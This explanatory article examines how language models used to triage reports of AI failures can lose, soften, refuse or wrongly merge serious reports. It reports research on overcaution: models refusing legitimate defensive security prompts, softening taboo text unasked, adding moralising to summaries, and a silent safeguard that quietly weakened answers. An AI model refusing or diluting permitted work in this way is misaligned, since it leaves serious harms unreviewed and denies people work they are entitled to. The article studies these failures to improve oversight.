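# Risks of using language models to triage reports of language model failures

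## What happens to a report of a model failure

Language model triage is the use of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to sort reports of AI failures by whether they are real, new and serious. The sorting helps decide who looks at each report and when. A failure report describes an AI system behaving harmfully or wrongly, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm or a coding assistant deleting somebody's files. The triage model is the language model that does some or all of the sorting, and the reported model is the system the report is about. The two can come from the same company, and can even be the same model.

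Sorting matters because many reports never get past it. A human sorter who misreads a report loses that one report, but a triage model that misreads a certain kind of report can misread nearly all of them, in every queue where it runs. People usually don't recheck the reports it closes. Few researchers have measured whether models downgrade or distort some kinds of failure when sorting reports about AI systems, so the question is still largely open. Much of the usable evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as the triage of ordinary software bugs.

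### Who files reports, and where they go

Reports come from red-teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the faults), ordinary users, journalists and automated tests. Where a report ends up depends a good deal on which channels the reporter knows about. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels. Four belong to developers (Anthropic, Google and two at OpenAI), three to security bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the rest mostly to public databases. Only 3 of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous, 9 allow public disclosure, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

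Most of the forms collect the model's name and little else about it, though developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, how the user accessed the model, and the location. Only two forms ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw, which recipients consider critical for setting priorities. Triage therefore often starts from an incomplete report. A person can ask the reporter for the missing details, but a triage model with no way to contact the reporter has to guess them or ignore the gap.

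The public databases depend heavily on the press. By spring 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public archive with human editors, had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors had read about an incident and passed the article on. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. The EU and California have mandatory reporting laws for AI incidents, and New York will follow in 2027, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports.

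### Why models do the sorting

The obvious reason to triage reports with language models is the volume of reports. The clearest figures come from software security, where AI tools have made it easier both to write a plausible report and to find a real flaw. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, said its reports more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026 and that most proved false, according to the Financial Times' *'Never-ending' AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes*. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's security submissions were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities.

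But some of the reports in this flood are valid. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives selected organisations access to a model that is unusually good at finding bugs. In its first update, Anthropic counted more than ten thousand critical or high-severity flaws after one month, and several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

In June 2026, Apple responded to the flood by introducing a cap on open reports and a 30-day cool-off period, and researchers who want a larger quota have to ask for one, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The cap soon blocked a real finding. Bynario, an Italian security startup, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential macOS bugs in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario had sent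 Apple eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026 when it hit the limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Leong's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (2026) cites an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000 for the exploit. Apple has since contacted Bynario and is reviewing its submissions. A cap avoids the risk of misreading reports, but it falls hardest on those who report most, who include both spammers and some of the best researchers.

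Language models can read every report. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic advises defenders to use current models to remove duplicate bug reports and to do a first round of triage for correctness and severity. Anthropic has an interest in this advice because it sells such models, though the alternatives have obvious drawbacks too. Walton (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a mailing list on open-source security, thought the suggestions were good but added that a project using AI both to find and to triage bugs needs a comprehensive set of positive and negative test cases, because at times few people will be overseeing the AI. The software company Elastic already runs a triage system built on models, and the MIT incident tracker uses a model to rate the severity of publicly recorded AI incidents.

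### One report, step by step

A constructed example illustrates the steps. A pharmacist in Recife, Brazil, writes in Portuguese to the developer of a health assistant. A mother had asked the assistant to confirm her child's paracetamol dose, which she typed as "2,5 ml" with the decimal comma used in Portuguese. The assistant told her to give 25 ml, and the child spent a night in hospital.

1. **Translation.** A model puts the letter into English and, quite properly, writes 2.5 for 2,5. The English is correct, and the cause of the failure has vanished from it.
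2. **Summary.** A model cuts five paragraphs to one line: the assistant gave an incorrect dose for a child. The night in hospital is gone.
3. **Merging.** A model compares the line with open reports, finds a dozen others about wrong doses, and attaches it to them. Those twelve concern an outdated drug table. Correcting the table will do nothing about the comma.
4. **Validity check.** If the report survives as a separate case, a model tries to reproduce the failure. It asks the question in English, with a decimal point, and gets the right answer.
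5. **Severity rating.** With no injury on record and no reproduction, the report gets a low score.
6. **Human decision.** A reviewer with two hundred reports to clear sees the line, the score and a proposed verdict. The pharmacist's letter is one click away.

Real systems combine or reorder these steps. None of the errors here is absurd on its own, and the first is barely an error. But each step uses the previous step's output, so a later step can correct an earlier error only by going back to the original letter.

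### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a pipeline of this kind on AI failures in public view. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its reports from the news. The monitor counts an event as an incident if an AI system has actually led to harm, and as a hazard if harm could plausibly follow but has not. A commercial platform, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. From there, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

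1. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, reads the remaining summaries and labels each event again as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models label the individual news articles in the same way, this time from the text of the articles. The event takes the most common label among them.
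4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as harm type, severity and country. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
5. The system picks out the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

None of the described steps involves a person. The description is also somewhat out of date. In November 2026, the explanations on the live site included reasoning about two labels that the methodology lacks, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use".

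The first step deserves more suspicion than it might seem to, because the smallest model in the chain makes the decision that is hardest to reverse. It decides from a short summary of each event, and no later step reviews the events it drops.

The vote in step 3 can turn an incident into a hazard. In the OECD's own example, an event that starts out as an incident has three articles, and it becomes a hazard if two of them are labelled as hazards. This can easily happen when somebody really was hurt. Suppose (this case is also constructed) that a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who goes to hospital. The local paper covers the injury. Two national papers then discuss whether cities should allow such robots, and mention the injury late or not at all. "Hazard" is a fair label for each national article taken alone, but the vote applies it to the whole event, even though one reliable article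 has established that someone was hurt. A rule that took the most serious well-supported label would avoid this, but it would let a single mistaken article turn a hazard into an incident.

Even the monitor's daily output is uncertain. The OECD's methodology gives around 10 incidents or hazards a day in a table, and an average of 30 a day in a note under the same table. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in spring 2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), and the live site, the OECD's *AIM*, showed about 18,935 in November, an increase of some 4,400 in roughly 200 days, or 20 to 25 a day. This estimate is rough because the OECD is also re-annotating older entries, but the figure of 10 probably dates from a period with fewer new entries. For comparison, the human editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries from February to April, a little over one a day.

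The number of distinct cases of real harm among the monitor's entries depends on who screens them. Allmendinger and colleagues rescreened its records up to September 2026, checking whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed, and merged records of the same case. This left 6,129 incidents that were not already in the two databases with human editors, well below the monitor's own count from the spring. Part of the drop comes from merging, so it is not an error rate. Some of the merging corrects a known weakness of the monitor, which collects articles for four days after an event and may record later coverage as a separate entry.

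Definitions of an incident also differ. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database counts near misses as incidents, such as self-driving cars running red lights. Under the OECD's definitions, the same event would be a hazard if nobody was harmed. A "hazard" label on an entry therefore does not by itself show that a model downgraded it.

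### Routing by fixed questions

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey and released in July 2026, uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement for the first sorting of reports. Its open-source web form begins with three yes/no questions, which ask whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear and whether the report follows the path for incidents, vulnerabilities or hazards. A yes to the third stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing such material can be a crime. Six fields are compulsory, and the long version has up to 30. The form produces a machine-readable file and uses the name of the affected model to propose which developers,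 security bodies and databases should receive it. Most of this routing is still only planned. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the demo delivers reports to only a few organisations.

The first of the three questions also separates incidents from hazards in the OECD's monitor, where models infer the answer from newspaper articles. FLARE-AI gets the answer from the person who found the flaw, using a rule that anyone can inspect and that works the same way for every report. The reporter can still be wrong. For example, a red-teamer who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can't know whether someone else has already used it to do harm.

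Fixed questions also determine only where a report goes, so the recipients still have to check, merge and rate it. If the routing eventually works as planned, a report of a flaw that affects a dozen companies will enter a dozen queues at once, which gives those companies another reason to use triage models.

### Counting the errors

Judging any of these pipelines starts with four counts. In the constructed example below, 50 of 1,000 reports are truly serious. The base rate is therefore 5%, which is about the share of genuine reports at curl.

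| | Truly serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline keeps | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Pipeline closes | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 reports that the pipeline keeps unnecessarily are false positives, and the 10 serious ones that it closes are false negatives. Recall is the share of serious reports that it keeps, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of kept reports that are serious, which is 40 of 100, or 40%. The share of correct verdicts is close to useless here, because this pipeline is correct on 930 of 1,000 reports, while one that closed every report unread would be correct on 950.

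A flood of junk reports lowers precision even if the model gets no worse. Suppose the base rate falls to 1% and the model treats each kind of report exactly as before. Of 1,000 reports, it now keeps 8 serious ones and about 62 others, so precision drops from 40% to 11%. Reviewers who open about eight useless reports for every good one will want a stricter filter, which usually closes more of the serious reports too. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, takes the opposite approach in its own bug hunting. It deliberately tunes its tools to over-report so that they miss less, though it also warns that speculative findings take up human attention in a triage queue.

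The table doesn't show which ten of the 50 serious reports the pipeline lost. Suppose 40 of the 50 were in English and 10 in other languages. The pipeline might have lost eight English reports and two others, as expected if language made no difference, or it might have lost all ten reports in other languages and no English ones. Overall recall is 80% in both cases, but in the second, recall for reports in other languages is zero.

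Triage errors can be random or systematic. Repeated reports mostly make up for random errors. If each report of a failure has a 20% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three reports of the same failure is less than 1%. Systematic errors affect some failure types, languages or developers more often than others, so if the first report of a failure gets lost, a third or even a thirtieth may get lost too.

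Voting across more articles reduces random labeling errors but makes systematic errors worse. Suppose each article about a harmful event has a 20% chance of being mislabeled "hazard" at random. A vote among three independent articles then gives the wrong label about 10% of the time, and a vote among nine about 2%. But if newspapers cover a kind of harm mainly as a policy debate, each article might have a 60% chance of being mislabeled "hazard". A vote among three articles would then give the wrong label 65% of the time, and a vote among nine 73%.

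Errors can also downgrade a report, distort it or do both. A model downgrades a report when it closes it, merges it into another or rates it lower than a careful human reader of the original would. It distorts a report when it changes the account of what happened, to whom or why, whether or not the rating also changes. Comparing verdicts can reveal a downgrade, but people can find a distortion only by comparing the text with the original.

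The OECD's monitor contains a real example of distortion. An August 2026 entry, *AI Systems Cause Security and Operational Risks in Cybersecurity and Forensics*, combines Apple's flood of bug reports with a separate matter, the use of generative AI to tamper with forensic DNA data. The entry is labelled "incident", so neither matter was downgraded. But the explanation for the label covers only Apple, and anyone looking for failures in forensic science would find an entry that is half about Apple's bug reports.

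An entry from November 2026 that is harder to classify concerns a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad, India, about cyberattacks that use AI agents. According to the model-written summary, the attacks have resulted in "significant financial fraud", but according to the model-written explanation beside it, no harm has occurred yet, so the entry is a hazard. At least one of these is wrong. If the summary is right, the monitor has misclassified an incident as a hazard, and if the explanation is right, the summary has turned a warning into a report of losses. A reader would have to check the original news articles to find out which is the case.

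## Translating and summarising reports

When a model translates or summarises a report, every later step is based on the model's version. That version is usually fluent, so if it leaves out the serious part, a reviewer has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

A language model that translates or summarises a report can lose or distort information in four main ways. It may replace slang, threats and coded terms with neutral words. It may drop hedges and conditions, or add ones the reporter didn't write. It may describe what the reported model said instead of quoting it. It may also refuse to process a passage, skip it or soften it because it is harmful.

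### One letter in three versions

All four happen in this constructed example. A teacher in Culiacán, Mexico, writes in Spanish to the developer of a writing assistant. A student had told the assistant that he wanted to prank a classmate who owed him money, and it wrote this message for him: "Si no pagas, el viernes te levantamos saliendo de la prepa." The verb *levantar* ordinarily means to lift or pick up, but in Mexican crime slang it means to abduct. The message then described what would happen to the classmate's little brother, and the teacher copied that part in full. She had tried the assistant herself and found that it refuses unless the user mentions a prank. The classmate has stayed away from school since he got the message. She ends by saying she doesn't know whether the student meant it.

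| | Teacher's letter | English translation | Two-line summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | "If you don't pay, on Friday we'll abduct you outside school" | "If you don't pay, on Friday we'll pick you up outside school" | "a rude message about a debt" |
| The brother | Full quotation | "and your brother will regret it" | Missing |
| The condition | Works only if the user mentions a prank | Same | Missing |
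| The harm | Classmate stays away from school | Same | Missing |
| The doubt | Did the student mean the threat? | "I don't know if it was serious" | "Reporter is unsure whether this is serious" |

The whole summary reads: "Writing assistant produced a rude message about a debt between students. Reporter is unsure whether this is serious."

A careful reader of the letter would rate it high, because the assistant writes credible kidnapping threats for anyone who calls them a prank, and a boy has already received one. A reader of the translation would see an unpleasant demand for money, an odd offer of a lift and a frightened student, and might rate it medium. A reader of the summary would see a complaint about tone and rate it low. A tester who asked the assistant for a threatening message without mentioning a prank would get a refusal and close the report.

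The change to the teacher's doubt is the most damaging. She was unsure about the student's intentions, but two small wording changes made her seem unsure about her own report.

A strong current model would probably translate *levantar* correctly, since the Mexican press uses it often. A model has much less evidence of what slang means when the slang is only a few months old or only one neighbourhood uses it.

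### What a rewrite loses

Machine translation does well on a basic test of whether it makes a text more toxic. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation systems for 1,600 languages, compared the toxicity of originals and translations in 207 languages and flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations for added toxicity. The paper takes this as a sign that the systems reliably preserve how toxic a text is. But the check flags only increases in toxicity, so it would miss a translation that turned a kidnapping threat into an offer of a lift.

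Losses are harder to measure because somebody has to recognise the threat in the original. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) aimed to preserve harmful expressions when translating Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and had people check the work. It still lists implied or context-dependent toxicity as an unsolved problem.

Dropping or adding hedges and conditions can push a report's rating in either direction. Dropping "could" makes a failure look worse than it is, as may have happened to the Hyderabad police warning in the OECD's monitor. Dropping "only if" tends to make a report look weaker, because whoever tries to reproduce the failure will leave out the step that causes it. Adding "allegedly" also weakens a report, even when the reporter attached a screenshot.

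Replacing a quotation with a description removes the evidence. "The assistant produced inappropriate content" could refer to a swear word or to instructions for poisoning a relative. A reviewer who sees only the description can't tell which it was, and a model that later compares the report with others will lack the same information.

### Softened and refused passages

Models soften offensive text even when nobody asks them to. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 English sentences containing slang, slurs and similar expressions, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times, with no instructions about tone. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which were which, on a four-level scale of formal or polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. On average, the paraphrases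 of taboo sentences were 1.7 levels milder, which is most of the way down to informal, and those of derogatory sentences were 0.87 of a level milder. One sentence that addressed somebody with an anti-gay slur came back beginning "Hello, individual".

The limits of the scale probably explain only a little of the drop. Sentences at the top could only move down, but sentences at the polite end, which could only move up, rose by just 0.16.

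GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3%), so counting refusals alone would have suggested that it handled this material almost perfectly. The experiment used a small model from 2024 and asked for paraphrases, so the size of the effect may be different for translations and summaries by current models. An instruction to preserve the tone might also remove much of the effect.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to triage. The researchers gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages and asked them to perform ordinary tasks on the text, including translation and summary. An automatic detector classed an average of 51% of the translations and 40% of the summaries as harmful. Chu and colleagues count these as safety failures because, they argue, a conscientious human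 translator would refuse to translate material such as instructions for building a weapon. In triage the same result is a success, because an accurate translation of a harmful passage is also harmful.

The other 49% of translations includes refusals, softened versions and harmful translations that the detector missed. Chu and colleagues don't separate these, so 49% isn't a measure of how many translations the models ruined. A summary can also be both accurate and harmless if it mentions that a passage contains instructions without repeating them.

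Outright refusal is a bigger problem in security work, where defenders and attackers use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts that students wrote while defending live computer systems in a US college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague answers that avoided the task. The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and none of the requests to read logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them.

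Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned it more often when the task looked suspicious, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could come from asking again. Still, anyone running a triage pipeline that opens every request by telling the model it is an authorised system should test whether this reduces refusals.

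Failure reports resemble these prompts. A report that a coding assistant wrote malware has to describe the malware, and the best reports include the malware itself. If refusal rates in triage were similar to those in the competition, the most thorough security reports would be the most likely to go unread. Newer models may do better, but Campbell and colleagues did not test any.

### When a weaker model does the reading

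Some systems now pass sensitive requests to a weaker model, which avoids a refusal but creates a less visible problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for possible misuse. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities through its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that it had deliberately routed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

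Anthropic has since narrowed the biology checks. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. Even if a triage prompt asks only for a two-line summary, working attack code quoted in the report can trigger the switch. Reports on the most dangerous subjects could therefore get the weaker reading.

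An average across all reports would hide this. In a hypothetical example, the stronger model recognises 90% of serious reports and the weaker one 80%. The checks divert 5% of all reports to the weaker model, but 60% of those about cybersecurity. Overall recall falls only from 90% to 89.5%, while recall for cybersecurity reports falls to 84%.

The true gap could be much smaller, because understanding a report about an exploit takes less skill than writing the exploit, and Opus 4.8 is a capable model. No published work seems to measure how these switches affect triage. The nearest evidence is in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, which says that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. This shows that the switches can interfere with testing a model, but not how much worse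 the weaker model's answers were.

A pipeline can also spread the problem to harmless reports. Switching is optional on Anthropic's developer interface. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a customer has turned it on and one request in a conversation goes to the weaker model, later requests in that conversation usually go straight there for about an hour. If a pipeline works through fifty reports in one conversation, a single report containing attack code could send all the reports after it to the weaker model. Starting a new conversation for each report avoids this.

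These switches are visible to the user, but at launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard that silently weakened its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Customers could not have detected it from their own logs, and some reports of AI failures are bound to involve that subject. Anthropic now lists the subject among those that trigger a visible switch.

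### How well models judge in other languages

A developer could skip translation and let the triage model judge each report in its original language. The closest evidence on how well this would work comes from studies in which models judge whether another model's answers are safe.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AI safety institutes and other government-backed bodies ran in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English and gave them to two openly available models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and so did people who knew the language. The model and the people disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in English, Kiswahili, Malay and Cantonese.

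So the amount of text a language has online is a poor guide to how well a model judges in it. Japanese had the worst result, even though it has far more online text than Kiswahili. The figures count disagreements in both directions, and most languages had few annotators, so the annotators probably made some of the mistakes.

The most common cause of disagreement was that the judging model accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man, whose address was in the prompt, could be used for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test needs and recommended legal advice. The judging model called this acceptable because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought the answer helped somebody test a person's DNA without consent. A triage model that judges in the same way would repeatedly downgrade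 reports of this type of failure, including those in English.

A judge can also contradict itself when only the language changes. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated about 350 prompts and their answers into five languages with Google Translate, then asked six models whether each answer was safe. They measured each model's agreement with itself across the six language versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For prompts about violence and other overt harms, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 among the five models for which they could calculate it.

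Cohere's Command-A, the model with the 0.09, gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time. It gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so its verdicts matched across languages almost automatically. The 0.09 reflects the few exceptions, which were mostly different answers in each language.

Results vary a lot with the language and the task. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, describes a study of Indian languages in which models and people agreed moderately when choosing the better of two answers (0.49 on a similar scale). Agreement was only 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time, and very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Rating a report's severity is more like scoring answers one at a time.

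Models seem to do much better in German. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine models mark answers to 3,800 medical questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did (0.694 against 0.709). But the physicians declined to judge more often as the questions got harder, while seven of the nine models did so in at most 0.51% of cases. A pipeline that sends reports to a person only when the model signals uncertainty may therefore rarely do so, even for difficult reports.

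Long records of what an AI agent did are harder still. In a later joint exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models judging these records often disagreed with human annotators and couldn't yet reliably replace them.

### Choices for intake in many languages

Machine translation is good enough for many purposes, and sometimes it is the better choice. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared ways of detecting toxic text in 17 languages. Translating into English first beat the best off-the-shelf detector in 13 of the 16 languages where the comparison was possible. But it beat detectors trained on the same kind of text in the original language in only three of seven languages. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, also judged toxicity better from translations in six of seven languages with little training data, though a much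 stronger model might gain less from translation.

Translation helped most where the translations were good, which tends to be the case for widely used languages. The safest option is to have the model judge both the original and the translation, and to send disagreements to a person. This doubles the model's work and gives reviewers more cases. In the experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, safety verdicts differed between languages in 0% to about 20% of comparisons, depending on the model and the subject. At those rates, 1,000 reports might produce up to 200 extra cases. Some errors would still get through, because a model that misses a threat in both versions produces no disagreement.

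Keeping the original report attached to its translation or summary lets someone else find an error later. Storing originals costs almost nothing, though they often contain names and other private details that a summary would leave out. Using them is a larger burden, because the model has more text to process when later steps receive both the original and the summary. A reviewer who can't read Spanish also gains little from a Spanish original.

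**Quoting outputs verbatim.** The simplest method is a separate box on the form for the reported model's exact words, which ordinary software can copy from step to step without a model rewriting them. Reviewers will have to read more disturbing material, and the quotations will trigger more refusals and switches to weaker models. Some quotations will also contain details that shouldn't circulate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that dangerous technical content can leak through translators, translation services and annotation platforms that haven't been vetted to handle it. A pipeline can hide such passages behind a click and restrict who may open them, as long as the summary mentions that they exist.

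**Logging refusals as a separate outcome** requires recognising them, and they come in several forms. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals written by the model, which are the hardest to detect because each is worded differently. The form can depend on the language of the prompt. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek returned an error code when it refused prompts in Chinese but sometimes wrote an apology when it refused prompts in English. Searching for apologies would therefore miss the Chinese refusals.

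With recent Claude models, a refusal by a classifier arrives as a normal, successful response, which contains no text if the classifier was triggered before the model wrote anything. Software that treats a missing severity score as zero would put some of the most dangerous reports at the bottom of the queue. The triage prompt itself can also cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that asking a model to write out its reasoning in an output field can do this, and many developers ask for that reasoning so that they can check verdicts later.

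The log should also record partial refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that rewrite hate speech in milder terms, uses the term for answers that complete the task but add moralising or safety advice. In a summary, these additions can take the place of facts about the failure.

The log should also record which model produced each answer. This is easy to do, and according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the institute's testing tool, Inspect, already does it. The harder part is that a person has to read every refused report. At the 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues found, this would be 122 of every 1,000 security reports, many of them long and technical.

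Some refusals are avoidable. After the Meta team trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation, the model refused less often in every language. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly widely used ones, but the extra training could make it worse in languages with little data. If Anthropic's safeguards keep blocking a security team's legitimate defensive work on Opus models, the team can apply to the company's verification programme.

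**Sending some languages to native speakers.** Native speakers catch slang and local context that a model misses, but they are expensive and slow, and for some subjects almost impossible to find. The Frontier Model Forum points out that judging a report on a subject such as biological weapons takes a native speaker who also knows the biology. For its own field, testing models for weapons and cyber risks, it suggests full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for others and a minimum standard for the rest. It also recommends checking model judges separately in each language before relying on them.

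A triage team could do the same, and should assign human readers to the languages where the model's measured error is highest. The joint test suggests that the team should not reserve its native speakers for small languages, because that would leave Japanese to the model. The team could measure the model's errors on its own reports by submitting the same report in two languages and comparing the results.

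Even native speakers of a report's language need to know which country the report concerns. The Cantonese prompts in the joint test were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the reviewers applied the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

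## Merging duplicate reports

After translating and summarising a report, a pipeline usually checks whether somebody has already reported the same failure. If it finds a match, it merges the new report into the old one, and the new report normally gets no separate decision. This saves work, because one fault in a popular system can produce hundreds of complaints. But a wrong merge is harder to notice than a wrong rejection, because someone already seems to be dealing with the problem.

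### How a pipeline finds duplicates

Having a language model compare each new report with every earlier one would be slow and expensive, so most systems narrow the search first:

1. A model turns the report into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors.
2. The system retrieves the earlier reports with the nearest vectors.
3. A language model compares the new report with each of these candidates and decides whether they match.

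The OECD's monitor groups its entries in this way.

If the true match isn't among the retrieved candidates, the language model can't find it, as *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) points out for software crash reports. The new report then becomes a separate case. Retrieving more candidates makes this less likely, but it also gives the model more chances to make a false match. Suppose a report describes a new failure, and the model has a 2% chance of wrongly matching it to each candidate. If the errors are independent, the model wrongly merges the report about 18% of the time with ten candidates (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 6% of the time with three.

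Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the candidates resemble one another. A model that confuses a new report with one complaint about paracetamol doses will probably confuse it with others like it. At the same 2% rate, this correlation lowers the total number of wrong merges but makes them systematic.

For ordinary software bugs, the error rate can be far below 2%. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) filtered pairs of bugs by six measures of similarity, then asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. In a test with 67 true matches among 17,177 pairs, the filter let through 2.7% of the pairs, including all the true matches. In each of five runs, the model found 65 or 66 of the matches and added at most one false match. This is at most about one error per 400 non-matching pairs that passed the filter. At that rate, comparing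 each new report with ten candidates would wrongly merge 2% to 3% of new reports. But these bugs came with line numbers and code snippets, which a report that a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm would not have.

### One symptom, several causes

Similarity is a good guide to which reports are duplicates only if similar reports have the same cause, and reports of AI failures often don't. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbeLLM* that vectors based only on the user's prompt tend to group failures by topic and mix different kinds of error. They therefore add a description of what the model got wrong before computing the vector.

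AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can fail with the same symptom for different reasons. If an agent fails to deliver a file, the computation may have been too hard, the agent may have stopped before saving, or the save itself may have failed. Each cause needs a different fix. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight broad categories and also grouped them by cause. The 264 failures in the category for incomplete work were spread over 163 of the cause-based groups. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that each common symptom label covered errors that had begun in 4 to 11 different combinations of stage and part of the system.

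The pharmacist's report from Recife shows how similarity can produce both kinds of mistake. The health assistant had read "2,5 ml" as 25 ml. Suppose a nurse in Hamburg reports, in German, that the assistant turned 1,5 mg of a blood thinner into 15 mg. Correcting how the assistant reads decimal commas would fix both failures, but the reports differ in language, country and drug. The pharmacist's report is much more similar to the dozen reports about an outdated drug table, which also concern wrong doses. A system that relies on similarity will tend to merge the pharmacist's report with those and open a new case for the nurse's. Multilingual vectors help somewhat by placing translations of the same text close together, but these reports aren't translations of each other.

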